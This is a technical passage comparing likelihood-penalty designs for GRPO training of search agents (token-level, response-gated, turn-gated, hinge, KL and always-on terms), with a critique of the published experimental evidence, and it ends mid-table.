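GRPO's usual KL term for each token is u − ln u − 1, where u is the token's reference probability divided by its current one. The term is zero only when u = 1, as *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out, so a token is penalised whether its probability has risen or fallen. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the term's gradient, which implies that the push on a token's log-probability is the KL weight times (u − 1).

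The table compares this push with those from the token-level penalty and from a term that always raises the log-likelihood of good responses. Positive entries mean an upward push, and each entry must still be multiplied by its term's weight.

| Token's probability relative to the snapshot | Token-level penalty | KL penalty | Always-on likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
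| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Down by 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Halved | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Down to one-ninth | 1 | 8 | 1 |

The KL term reacts weakly to small falls in probability and strongly to large ones, which suits outlier tokens. But it also pulls down tokens that training has raised. With a fixed reference and a KL weight of 0.4, which would match the bonus for a token whose probability has halved, the useful search query whose probability rose from 0.05 to 0.70 gets a downward push of 0.37. The likelihood penalty does not affect this token. At the KL weight of 0.001 that Deng and colleagues used, the downward push is negligible, but the term also gives negligible protection, since a token would have to fall to 1/401 of its reference probability before the KL push reached 0.4.

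The KL term usually applies to wrong responses too, so when GRPO lowers the probability of a wrong token below its reference value, the KL term pushes it back up. A likelihood penalty does this only for wrong responses in the preserving set.

Yao and colleagues instead criticize the usual KL term for measuring only each token's own divergence from the reference, when an early token also affects what the model writes next and so how far later tokens will diverge. They correct this by adding the log-ratios of all later tokens to each token's weight. The likelihood penalty doesn't need this correction because it is only meant to restore the probability of particular recorded responses.

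### Comparison with an always-on likelihood term

Developers can also train the model to imitate good responses, whether or not those responses have become less likely. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Klear-Reasoner*, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and programming. They averaged a language-modelling loss over the tokens of all correct rollouts and added it to the reinforcement-learning loss with a weight of 0.1, expecting it to make better use of correct responses and to anchor the model. The standard loss averages log-probabilities and gives every token the same weight, as in the table above, but their printed formula averages probabilities, which would give unlikely tokens less weight.

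Su and colleagues compared four weights in runs of 100 steps, testing each model on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Weight of the likelihood term | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| 0.05 | 77.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| 0.2 | 78.4% | 69.6% |

The best weight raised the score by 1.2 points in one year and 2.4 in the other. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so each gain is less than one problem. This is weak evidence of a benefit, though it suggests that a small always-on term is safe over a short run.

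Unlike the likelihood penalty, an always-on term can support good responses even with a single update per batch. It also keeps raising the probability of tokens that have risen beyond the clipping limit, where ordinary GRPO stops, and this can make the model's output too narrow. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on correct responses made a single attempt more likely to succeed but reduced the variety of the output, so the model did worse when it had many attempts at each problem. Those runs left out the wrong responses altogether, so a small extra term should have a milder effect.

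For the same weight, the always-on term resists small shifts less than the token-level penalty does. In the group of ten right responses, suppose the probability of "search" has risen from 0.6 to 0.7. The always-on term pushes all ten tokens up, and the six "search" tokens largely offset the four "answer" tokens, so the net push on the logit of "search" is 6 − 10 × 0.7 = −1. The token-level penalty pushes up only the four "answer" tokens, so its push on the same logit is −4 × 0.7 = −2.8. As the shift shrinks towards zero, the always-on term's push also approaches zero, while the penalty's approaches −2.4.

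## Switching the penalty on by whole response or by turn

A gate turns on the token-level penalty only if a response lost more likelihood at some tokens than it gained at others.

Let D be the sum of a response's positive token drops, and R the sum of the rises at its other tokens. The drop of the whole response is then D − R. The table gives three penalties for one response, before division by the number of protected tokens, with two numerical examples.

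| Penalty | Formula | D = 0.40, R = 0.70 | D = 0.40, R = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | D | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Response gate | D if D > R, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Sequence hinge | max(0, D − R) | 0 | 0.15 |

Deng and colleagues introduced the response gate in the first version of their paper and replaced it with a gate for each turn in the revised version. They call the preferred method LLDS in both versions, so anyone comparing results or code under that name needs to check which gate it refers to. In the model card, they mark the turn gate with an A, for "action", and the response gate with an R. They did not test the sequence hinge, which comes from preference training.

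When a response's gate is closed, its penalty is zero, but its tokens still count toward N_P, which divides the total penalty. In a response whose gate is open, a token whose likelihood has fallen therefore gets the same bonus as under the token-level penalty. If the code divided only by the number of tokens in responses with open gates, the bonus would be larger when fewer gates were open.

### The order of the three penalties

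The hinge is never larger than the response-gated penalty, which is never larger than the token-level penalty. There are two cases to check:

- If D ≤ R, the hinge and the gated penalty are both zero, and the token-level penalty D is zero or more.
- If D > R, the hinge is D − R and the other two penalties are both D. Since R is never negative, D − R is at most D.

The response-gated penalty equals either the token-level penalty or zero. The two differ only when a protected response's overall likelihood rose or stayed the same while some of its tokens became less likely. When displacement is so widespread that nearly every correct response is losing likelihood, the two penalties are almost the same.

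The gate can relieve the over-constraint that Deng and colleagues attribute to the token-level penalty, but only in some responses. In the earlier group of ten that weakly favours searching over answering directly, the token-level penalty shrank the gap from 2 to 1.2. Suppose the probability of "answer" has fallen from 0.50 to 0.48, a drop of 0.04 in log-probability. If the log-probabilities of the other 100 tokens in each direct answer have risen by 0.001 each, R is 0.10, the gate closes and the gap returns to 2. If they have fallen by 0.001 each, the gate opens and the gap is 1.2 again. Whether the penalty counters the shift towards searching therefore depends on changes in the likelihood of the other tokens, not on whether searching works better.

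The hinge can have a smaller value than the response-gated penalty and still push harder. When a response has lost likelihood, the hinge has the same slope for every token's log-probability, so it pushes up even the tokens that have already risen. The response gate pushes up only the fallen tokens. Suppose 60 tokens fall by 0.01 each and 40 rise by 0.01 each. The hinge is 0.20, a third of the gated penalty of 0.60, yet it pushes up 100 tokens instead of 60. In effect, the hinge is the always-on likelihood term, switched off when the response has not lost likelihood.

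This makes the hinge less precise, because training can reduce the penalty by making routine wording even more likely while a damaged token's probability stays the same. The gradient on each routine token's logit is small, but a long response has many such tokens, and their effects add up.

### The jump at the threshold

The response-gated penalty is discontinuous. When D is 5.00, lowering R from 5.01 to 4.99 raises this penalty from zero to 5.00, while the hinge rises only from zero to 0.01.

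The comparison D > R has no useful gradient. A very small change in a token's probability almost never opens or closes the gate, and automatic differentiation treats the gate as a constant. Raising the probability of a token that had already risen could close the gate and remove the whole penalty, but the gradient does not account for this. While the gate is open, the gated penalty has exactly the same gradient as the token-level penalty.

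Training uses the penalty's gradient, so the jump in the penalty's value mainly affects the logs. The jump in the gradient matters more, and both the gate and the hinge have one. When D passes R, the hinge's gradient goes from zero to full weight on every token in the response, while the gate's gradient switches on only for tokens whose likelihood has fallen. The token-level penalty switches on one token at a time, so its total gradient changes more gradually as a response drifts.

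Long responses are often so close to the threshold that chance decides whether the penalty applies. Suppose the log-probabilities of 1,000 tokens change independently, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and no trend up or down. D and R will each be about 8, but the typical difference between them is only about 0.6. The penalty is then either about 8 or zero, with roughly equal probability. For changes of this kind, the jump is about 0.4√T times the typical net change, where T is the number of tokens, or about 4 times for 100 tokens and 13 times for 1,000.

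Rounding error can have the same effect at the first update on a batch. In exact arithmetic, D and R are both zero at that update, so the gate stays closed. If the training program gets slightly different log-probabilities when it recalculates them, about half the gates will open, and their fallen tokens will get the full bonus. A margin, which the formulas of Deng and colleagues lack, would prevent this by opening the gate only if D − R exceeded the noise measured at the first update.

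A smooth gate could replace the on/off switch. GSPO has a related switch, clipping, which can remove all of a response's gradients because of a few unusual tokens. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces this clipping with a weight for each token that declines gradually as the token's ratio moves away from 1. Models trained this way kept learning for longer than with GSPO or GRPO and reached higher accuracy before training became unstable. But the new weight also acts on single tokens and declines faster in wrong responses, so the result cannot be attributed to smoothness alone.

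A smooth gate for a likelihood penalty could multiply D by a sigmoid of (D − R) / 0.5, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as D − R increases. With D = 8, the penalty would be 3.6 when D − R is −0.1 and 4.4 when it is +0.1, instead of 0 and 8. The code has to treat the sigmoid as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise, at D = R, every token in the response gets an extra push of 4, eight times the intended 0.5 on the fallen tokens. Nobody seems to have tried a smooth gate for this purpose.

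### What the response total can detect

The response gate has the advantage of revealing weak trends, because it adds up many small changes. The next table uses the same 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 0.02 and adds an average shift of 0.002 per token in either direction. The figures are average penalties before division by length.

| Average change per token | Token-level penalty | Response gate | Sequence hinge |
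|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 0.002 | 7.0 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| None | 8.0 | 4.1 | 0.25 |
| Drop of 0.002 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

A response that loses 0.002 per token keeps only 14% of its probability, while one that gains 0.002 per token becomes seven times as likely. The token-level penalty is nearly the same for both, because most of its value comes from scatter present in both. The response gate applies almost the whole penalty to the first and almost none to the second. Real token changes are correlated, which makes the separation less clean, but the gate still uses more information than a rule applied to each token alone.

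The same addition can hide a large loss at one token. Suppose the log-probabilities of 1,000 routine tokens each rise by 0.001, while the probability of one decisive token falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Then R is 1.00 and D is ln(0.9 / 0.4) = 0.81. The response has become 21% more likely, so the response gate and the hinge both give zero penalty. The token-level penalty is 0.81 and pushes the decisive token's probability back up.

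If the decisive token opens a search call, and the model gets the question wrong without searching, then a fall from searching nine times out of ten to four does real harm. The rises elsewhere do little to make up for it, because they make one wording of the routine text more likely when most other wordings would have worked just as well. A gate based on the likelihood of the exact response still lets those rises offset the fall in searching.

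The opposite error is also possible. If the decisive token rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while each routine token falls by 0.001, D is 1.00 and R is 0.81. The gate opens, and the penalty pushes up the probabilities of 1,000 tokens that barely moved, even though the decisive token has become more likely.

Gao and colleagues found that the variance of the token log-ratios within a response was usually below 0.02, across more than 100,000 responses and a billion tokens from two Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. This supports their claim that a response's average describes its typical token well, but the average can still hide large changes in a few tokens. In the example with the decisive token, the variance is only 0.0007. A response of 10,000 tokens could contain about 300 equally damaged tokens and still have a variance below 0.02.

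GSPO, which uses a response's average ratio, may have the same weakness. *SSPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GSPO clipped almost no tokens during training on mathematics, and that its training reward swung widely and dropped abruptly several times late in the run. *SSPO* argues that extreme tokens escape clipping because the other tokens in the response dilute them. In the masking example, the decisive token's ratio is 0.44, far outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the response's average ratio is 1.0002. The clipping rate could instead be low simply because average ratios vary so little that they would almost never fall outside a range chosen for single tokens. The response gate avoids that problem because it uses only the sign of the total, but masking is still possible because gains on other tokens can outweigh a concentrated loss.

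Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related limit. They measure the KL divergence at each token position between the model being trained and the policy that wrote the rollouts. In their proof, the divergence is 1 in a context that occurs with probability p and zero everywhere else. The expected total over a response is then p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero while the largest divergence remains 1, so no bound on the expected total can limit the largest divergence. Their total contains no negative terms, so it can miss a large divergence only if that divergence is rare. D − R is an even weaker guide to the worst position, because rises cancel drops.

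Li and colleagues therefore leave a whole response out of the update if its largest divergence exceeds a threshold. A likelihood penalty could similarly switch on if any token's drop exceeded, say, 0.5. This trigger would catch the fall from 0.9 to 0.4 but miss a response in which every token slipped by 0.002, so the comparison of D and R would still be needed. It would also switch on more often in long responses, which have more chances to contain an outlier. This too is untested for likelihood penalties.

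### Gating each turn separately

The turn gate makes the same comparison within each turn. If D_t is the sum of the drops in turn t and R_t the sum of the rises, the penalty for a response is

Σ over turns of (D_t if D_t > R_t, otherwise 0)

Deng and colleagues chose the turn gate because a turn can lose likelihood while the whole response gains it, or the reverse. In the first case, the response gate doesn't protect the turn. In the second, it penalises even small drops within a turn whose overall likelihood rose. The turn gate had the highest average in each of their comparisons.

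Their theory gives a further reason, since each turn of a correct response has its own total of harmful and helpful effects, and these totals add up to the change in the response's likelihood. A search agent's correct and incorrect responses are most alike in the first turn, so one update can lower that turn's likelihood and raise the last turn's.

Compared with the response gate, the turn gate can penalise more or less, depending on what happened to the response as a whole:

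- If the response became more likely, the response gate gives zero. The turn gate gives at least as much, and more if any turn lost likelihood.
- If the response became less likely, the response gate penalises every fallen token. The turn gate leaves out those in turns that held steady or gained, so it penalises the same amount or less. It can't be zero, because the total can only fall if at least one turn fell.

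The turn gate's penalty always lies between the sequence hinge and the token-level penalty. The response's net drop is the sum of D_t − R_t over its turns. Leaving out turns where this difference is negative never lowers the sum, and neither does replacing D_t − R_t with D_t in the remaining turns. The result is the turn-gated penalty, which cannot exceed the token-level penalty D because it counts only some of the drops.

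The table below shows three responses, each with two turns of three tokens. Negative numbers are rises. The number in brackets is how many tokens each penalty pushes up.

| Response | Drops in turn 1 | Drops in turn 2 | Token-level | Response gate | Turn gate | Sequence hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.20, −0.10 | 0.05, −0.60, −0.25 | 0.55 (3) | 0 (0) | 0.50 (2) | 0 (0) |
| B | 0.05, −0.30, −0.05 | 0.60, 0.10, −0.10 | 0.75 (3) | 0.75 (3) | 0.70 (2) | 0.30 (6) |
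| C | 0.04, −0.20, −0.14 | 0.06, −0.30, −0.06 | 0.10 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

In response A, the first turn's log-likelihood fell by 0.40, so the turn kept 67% of its probability. The second turn's log-likelihood rose by 0.80, making the response as a whole 49% more likely, so the response gate and the hinge leave the first turn unprotected. The turn gate penalises the two fallen tokens in the first turn and ignores the drop of 0.05 within the second. It was designed to protect a first turn like this when the turn contains a good search query that also appears in wrong responses.

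Response B became less likely because its second turn lost 0.60. Here the two gates differ by only 0.05, which is the small drop within the first turn, a turn that improved overall. The hinge has the smallest value, but it raises the likelihood of all six tokens, including three that had already become more likely.

Both turns of response C improved, so only the token-level penalty applies, to two drops of 0.04 and 0.06. This is the clearest example of the over-constraint that Deng and colleagues want to avoid, though the penalty is small.

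If the three responses were the whole preserving set, dividing each total by 18 would give an average of 0.078 for the token-level penalty, 0.067 for the turn gate, 0.042 for the response gate and 0.017 for the hinge. The hinge has the lowest average but pushes up six tokens, twice as many as the response gate. The logged value of the penalty is therefore a poor basis for comparing designs, and the share of protected tokens that receive a push is more useful to record.

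How much the turn gate adds depends on how often responses like A occur, which cannot be determined from the published curves. In the run that collapsed, both turns lost likelihood on average. If both turns of a response lose likelihood, both gates open and the two penalties are identical. The turn gate would matter most earlier in the run, while some second turns were still gaining likelihood. Deng and colleagues do not report how often the gates disagreed, but anyone who logs likelihood drops by turn can count this before training with either gate.

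The number and length of turns also matter. The two gates are identical for a response with no tool call, which has only one turn, and responses in the search runs had only a few turns. The difference should be larger for an agent that makes 50 tool calls, because the response gate combines 50 different decisions into one total. But the turn gate can still miss a drop in some tokens if others in the same turn rise. If 200 routine tokens each rise by 0.001 in log-probability, they can offset a total drop of up to 0.20 in the search query, enough to take one token's probability from 0.90 to 0.74.

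One variant leaves the final answer out of the penalty. Its formula in the first version of the paper gives only the sum over the remaining tokens, so it's unclear whether the answer still counts towards the gate. If it does, a large rise in the answer's likelihood can switch off the penalty for the reasoning before it, even though the variant is meant to protect reasoning and tool use. Removing the answer from both the gate and the penalty avoids this.

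### Choosing a unit where there are no tool calls

A mathematics solution written without tools is a single turn, so the turn gate and the response gate are identical. Engineers could instead divide the text into sentences, paragraphs or reasoning steps and gate each one. Nobody seems to have tested a likelihood penalty on these units, and the only support for them comes from arithmetic and from studies of other parts of the training objective.

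The table shows a trade-off, assuming as before that token changes are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02. The second and third columns show how often the gate opens if the average token falls or rises by 0.002, respectively. The last column shows how far one token can fall from a probability of 0.90 without opening the gate if every other token in its unit rises by 0.001.

| Unit | Gate opens when likelihood is falling | Gate opens when likelihood is rising | Lowest probability that stays masked |
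|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 54% | 46% | 0.90 |
| Sentence of 20 tokens | 67% | 33% | 0.88 |
| Paragraph of 200 tokens | 92% | 8% | 0.74 |
| Response of 1,000 tokens | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.33 |

Small units expose local damage but often switch the penalty on or off by chance. Larger units detect a weak, uniform trend more reliably, but they can mask local damage. Under these assumptions, a unit of a few hundred tokens seems a fair compromise, though many of a search agent's turns are shorter than that.

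Several methods already compute the probability ratio over units between a single token and a whole response. In *SSPO*, Yang and colleagues gave all the tokens in a segment the same ratio and compared ways of dividing mathematics solutions into segments. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, splitting at blank lines gave the best average on five benchmarks, 45.54%, followed by single line breaks at 45.27%. GSPO's whole-response ratios scored 44.42%, ahead of splitting at full stops (43.71%) and GRPO's token ratios (43.01%). Yang and colleagues suggest that blank lines often mark the end of a step in the reasoning. Full stops are a crude guide in mathematics because they also appear in decimals.

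The differences are small. With the 7-billion-parameter model, blank-line segments scored 53.99% and whole responses 53.75%. One of the five benchmarks has 30 problems, so a single answer there changes the average by 0.67 points, and the gap between the two scores is no real difference.

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, uses sentences as the unit for ratios and clipping, and reports steadier training and better results on AIME 2025. This shows that sentence units can work at a trillion parameters. Other papers use units that follow the reasoning more closely. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) uses reasoning steps, and *HISPO* (2026) uses segments derived from entropy, arguing that GSPO does not distinguish the parts of a reasoning trace.

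*Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) compares tokens, segments and whole responses as units for estimating how much each part of a response contributed to its reward. Estimates for single tokens were only marginally better than estimates for segments, while a single estimate for the whole response was considerably worse. Segment boundaries chosen by the method gave higher accuracy than line breaks or fixed-length segments, even with less sampling. Credit for a reward is a different quantity from lost likelihood, so the ranking of units may not apply to a gate.

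Splitting responses at blank lines is the easiest method to start with, since it needs no extra model and did best among the simple rules in *SSPO*. Engineers should fix the boundaries when the rollout is sampled and use them for both the old and the current log-probabilities. They should also log the number of units per response, because if the model stops writing blank lines during training, each response becomes one unit and the paragraph gate becomes a response gate without any change to the code.

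## What the direct comparisons found

Only Deng and colleagues have compared the token-level penalty, the response gate and the turn gate in the same experiment. Search agents trained with any of the three scored higher than agents trained with plain GRPO on the same questions, and results from two other groups mostly support the view that a penalty helps. The turn gate scored highest in every comparison, but its lead is small and may have causes other than the gate.

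### Setup and scores

The experiment follows the Search-R1 recipe, with a search tool that returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each size of Qwen2.5 comes as a Base model, trained only to predict text, and an Instruct model, trained further to follow instructions.

Some runs trained only on Natural Questions (NQ), real search-engine queries that usually need one fact. Others added HotpotQA, whose multi-hop questions require the model to combine facts from several passages. To save time, Deng and colleagues lowered Search-R1's limit of four turns to two for the NQ-only runs and three for the others.

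They tested each model on three single-hop question sets (NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA) and four multi-hop sets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle), and scored answers by exact match with a reference answer. The table gives the plain average of the seven scores for the 3-billion-parameter models. In the last row, GSPO replaces GRPO as the base method.

| Model and training questions | No likelihood penalty | Token-level | Response gate | Turn gate |
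|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B-Base, NQ | 0.303 | 0.321 | 0.323 | 0.332 |
| 3B-Instruct, NQ | none reported | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.330 |
| 3B-Base, NQ and HotpotQA | 0.312 | no run | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| 3B-Instruct, NQ and HotpotQA | 0.336 | no run | 0.419 | 0.441 |
| GSPO, NQ and HotpotQA | 0.331 | no run | 0.442 | 0.451 |

The token-level penalty appears only in the two NQ rows, so there is no direct evidence on how it compares with the gates when training includes multi-hop questions, where Deng and colleagues consider gating most useful.

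### Small gaps and small question sets

The average gives equal weight to question sets of very different sizes. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists 14,267 questions for PopQA and only 125 for Bamboogle. One Bamboogle question therefore counts as much as 114 PopQA questions and moves the overall average by 0.0011.

This matters for the comparison between the token-level penalty and the response gate. The next table breaks down the scores for 3B-Base trained on NQ.

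| Question set | Number of questions | GRPO | Token-level | Response gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 3,610 | 0.440 | 0.462 | 0.478 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.582 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| PopQA | 14,267 | 0.413 | 0.464 | 0.449 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 0.265 | 0.286 | 0.288 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12,576 | 0.244 | 0.248 | 0.250 |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Bamboogle | 125 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.129 |

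On the six larger sets, the two penalties' scores both total 2.132. The response gate's lead of 0.002 comes entirely from Bamboogle, where it answered about two more questions correctly. Deng and colleagues call this a notable gain and a sign of better multi-hop reasoning. But the response gate gained only 0.002 on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and lost 0.001 on MuSiQue. If every question counted equally, the token-level penalty would lead by roughly 160 correct answers out of 51,713, mainly because of PopQA.

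The turn gate's lead over the response gate is larger, at 0.007 to 0.022, but in at least two of the five rows it depends on a single question set. For 3B-Base with HotpotQA, the turn gate scored 0.210 on Bamboogle and the response gate 0.153, a difference of about seven questions. That difference adds 0.008 to the average, slightly more than the whole lead of 0.007, so the turn gate had no advantage on the other six sets combined.

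By a rough calculation, the limited number of test questions would give each average in that row a standard error of about 0.005, mostly from Bamboogle, even if training always produced the same model. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.008 if their errors were independent. The true figure is probably somewhat lower because both models answer the same questions, but a lead of 0.007 could still easily arise by chance.

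For 3B-Instruct trained on NQ, the important result is on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the response gate scored 0.193, against 0.250 for the token-level penalty and 0.266 for the turn gate. The set has 12,576 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain such a gap. The response-gated model even scored below the 0.244 that the Search-R1 researchers recorded for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answering without search.

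The low score is consistent with the main theoretical objection to the response gate, which is that gains in some turns can leave damaged turns unprotected. It is the experiment's best evidence for a specific weakness in one design.

This result comes from only one run, and it has another possible explanation. In the first version of the paper, Deng and colleagues list this run among those in which the model searched only once per question, which is a handicap on questions that need two facts. The response gate also made up the difference from the token-level penalty across the other six sets, since the two averages are equal. General damage to searching should have lowered more than one of the scores.

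### One run for each design

Deng and colleagues report no repeated runs and no error bars. Two runs with identical settings can end with different scores, because chance affects which responses the model samples and which of them earn a reward. Without repeats, we can't tell how much of a lead comes from the gate rather than from chance.

This variation could be large for search agents, because their scores depend heavily on whether the model learns to search more than once. In the first version of the paper, 3B-Base with HotpotQA scored 0.360 when it searched once per question, and 0.430 when a change in how answer tokens were treated led it to search more than twice. That difference of 0.070 is ten times the turn gate's lead for that model. If chance affects when a model learns to search a second time, it could easily reverse a ranking.

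The number of runs needed for a reliable ranking depends on how much their results vary. If the true difference between two designs is 0.01 and repeated runs of each design have a standard deviation of 0.01, researchers would need about 16 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 0.005, four runs of each would be enough.

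The strongest argument for the turn gate is that it leads in all five rows. If the two gates were equally good and every row were an independent, fair comparison, this would happen only one time in 32. That is some evidence for the turn gate, but the history of the scores makes it doubtful that every comparison was fair.

### What changed between the two versions of the paper

Deng and colleagues also raised the default penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 0.2 when they switched to the turn gate. However, several scores in the revised comparison match the first version to the third decimal place, so they probably come from the same runs. The next table shows how this affects the comparison between the gates.

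| Model and training questions | Lead of the turn gate over the response gate | Response-gated score in the first version |
|---|---|---|
| 3B-Base, NQ | 0.009 | 0.323, unchanged |
| 3B-Instruct, NQ | 0.011 | 0.319, unchanged |
| 3B-Base, NQ and HotpotQA | 0.007 | 0.360, now 0.353 |
| 3B-Instruct, NQ and HotpotQA | 0.022 | 0.419, unchanged |
| GSPO, NQ and HotpotQA | 0.009 | not included |

If the unchanged scores come from runs with λ = 0.1 and the turn-gated runs used λ = 0.2, those rows differ in penalty weight as well as in gate. The stronger penalty could then explain part or all of the lead in those rows, including the largest lead, 0.022, which would otherwise be the most convincing.

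The one response-gated score that changed also casts doubt on the ranking. For 3B-Base with HotpotQA, the Bamboogle score fell from 0.201 in the first version to 0.153 in the revision, a difference of about six questions. This alone lowers the response gate's average from 0.360 to 0.353. The turn gate's average is 0.360, so the two gates would have tied with the earlier score. The change could come from a new training run or from a second evaluation of the same model, but in either case it moved the response gate's average by as much as the revision's gap between the two gates.

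Two comparisons avoid the problem of old scores because both scores in each are new in the revision. With GSPO as the base method, the turn gate scores 0.009 higher than the response gate. For 3B-Instruct trained on NQ, the turn gate scores 0.011 higher than the token-level penalty. Both differences are small enough that repeated runs are needed to confirm them.

Comparing the designs at the same weight λ would also be unfair. Suppose half the protected responses became more likely overall, and every response contains the same number of tokens whose likelihood fell. The response gate then switches off the penalty for half of those tokens, so at the same λ the token-level penalty pushes up twice as many. This makes the token-level penalty stronger as well as less selective. If it scores lower, a smaller weight might fix the problem without any gate. A better experiment would tune λ separately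 for each design, or choose weights that give the same total push, and then compare the best results.

The headline figures also rose between versions. In the first version, Deng and colleagues reported relative gains over plain GRPO of 37.8% for the 3-billion-parameter models and 32.0% for the 7-billion-parameter models. In the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, they report 45.2% and 37.1%. The increase is not evidence for the turn gate, because the default weight changed along with the gate. The earlier 37.8% also came from the variant that leaves the final answer out of the penalty. In the model card for their released 7-billion-parameter model, Deng and colleagues state that the turn gate performs best, but they give no scores for the gates at that size.

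### How much the penalty improves on plain GRPO

The penalties' benefit over plain GRPO is much larger than the differences between penalty designs. With HotpotQA in the training data, the response gate raised the average score by 0.041 for 3B-Base and 0.083 for 3B-Instruct. In the first version, it raised 7B-Base from 0.350 to 0.462 and 7B-Instruct from 0.396 to 0.469. Training rewards also kept rising in all four response-gated runs shown beside the plain GRPO runs that collapsed.

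The penalty also improved GSPO, which scored 0.331 without it, close to the GRPO baselines, and 0.442 or 0.451 with a gate. Response-level clipping evidently did not provide the same benefit as a likelihood penalty in this task.

Most of the baselines are not matched runs, however. For training with HotpotQA, Deng and colleagues took the GRPO scores from the Search-R1 paper, which used the best checkpoint from before each run collapsed. This favours GRPO more than testing the collapsed model would, but the penalised runs could train for longer and had a different limit on turns. The gain therefore reflects both the penalty's effect on each update and the benefit of many more updates.

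The comparison on NQ alone is better matched, because Deng and colleagues do not mark the GRPO score of 0.303 for 3B-Base as coming from the earlier paper. The three penalties raised that score by 0.018, 0.020 and 0.029, which are much smaller gains than those with HotpotQA. With the token-level penalty, most of the improvement came from single-hop questions, including a gain of 0.051 on PopQA, which is far too large for the choice of test questions to explain.

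The evidence shows no improvement for 3B-Instruct trained on NQ. The only GRPO score for that model is 0.336, from training that also included HotpotQA, and all three penalties scored lower. The additional training questions may explain this, but there is no GRPO run on NQ alone for a fair comparison.

GRPO is also a weak baseline for this task. The Search-R1 researchers trained the same models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second model to predict rewards and is usually more stable here. Their 7B-Base model scored 0.431 with PPO. The response-gated GRPO model scored 32% higher than plain GRPO but only 7% higher than PPO. The 7% figure is more relevant to engineers who have the resources to run PPO.

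The revised version adds a model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B-Base. With plain GRPO, the model scored 0.212 because it never learned to use the search tool. With the turn gate, it learned to search and scored 0.374, so the penalty did more than preserve an existing skill. Without runs of the other two designs, the result supports using a penalty but doesn't show whether the turn gate is better than the others.

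### Tests by other research groups

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between all three designs. Wu and colleagues did test one version of the penalty against their own method, CalibAdv, which adjusts advantages instead. They trained on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, allowed up to four searches, and used F1, a measure of word overlap that gives partial credit, for both the reward and the final test. They don't give the penalty weight, and they describe the penalty as a term that stops responses with non-negative advantages from losing likelihood, which would fit any of the three designs.

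| Model | Plain GRPO, average F1 | With the penalty, average F1 | Step at which plain GRPO collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.15 | 54.70 | 58 of 205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.75 | 49.52 | 40 of 205 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.64 | no usable model | 292 of 410 |

On the first two models, the penalty prevented collapse and raised the average by about five points. This is good independent support, because the training questions and reward differed and one model came from another family. Both penalised models still scored about two points below CalibAdv.

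As in the original experiment, the gain partly reflects longer training. Wu and colleagues tested a collapsed run at its last saved checkpoint before the collapse, so they compared a GRPO model from before step 58 with a penalised model from step 205. Another of their experiments supports this. They put the tag that opens the model's reasoning into the prompt, so GRPO no longer trained on it. Right and wrong responses share this tag, and it had received conflicting updates. With this change alone, Qwen2.5-7B completed all 205 steps and scored 52.63, achieving about 60% of the gain from the penalty.

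A penalty usually beats plain GRPO, but Qwen2.5-3B is the clearest exception. The penalised model never began to learn effectively, while plain GRPO trained for 292 steps before it collapsed. Wu and colleagues argue that the penalty restricted exploration and trapped the model in a poor solution.

The choice of protected responses could explain this. Early in training, a large share of the groups in their runs contained no correct response, and the usual preserving set protects the wrong answers in such groups. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and Deng and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models did learn under a similar rule. Repeating the failed run with a smaller weight, and again without the groups that have no correct response, would help separate the possible causes.

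In *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) arrived at almost the same penalty from a different diagnosis. They were concerned that GRPO gives almost no weight to a good token once its probability has fallen far below the old value. They therefore add 0.1 times the log-ratio of every token that has become less likely in a response with positive advantage. This token-level penalty has a narrower preserving set and adds 0.1 to the advantage of each token in it, compared with 0.4 in the earlier example with λ = 0.2 and half the tokens protected.

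They trained on NQ and HotpotQA, a combination for which Deng and colleagues have no token-level run. Their 3B-Base model scored 0.433 and their 3B-Instruct model 0.442, compared with 0.360 and 0.441 for the turn gate. The token-level penalty can therefore match the turn gate's scores without any gate. But these models were trained with an F1 reward, which gives partial credit, and could search up to five times, so the higher 3B-Base score does not show that the token-level penalty is better. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a study of how to train search agents, likewise warns that earlier work had not compared retrieval, rewards and training data under one setup.

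The comparisons within the study by Li and colleagues are more useful. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 300 steps with four objectives:

| Objective | Average exact match |
|---|---|
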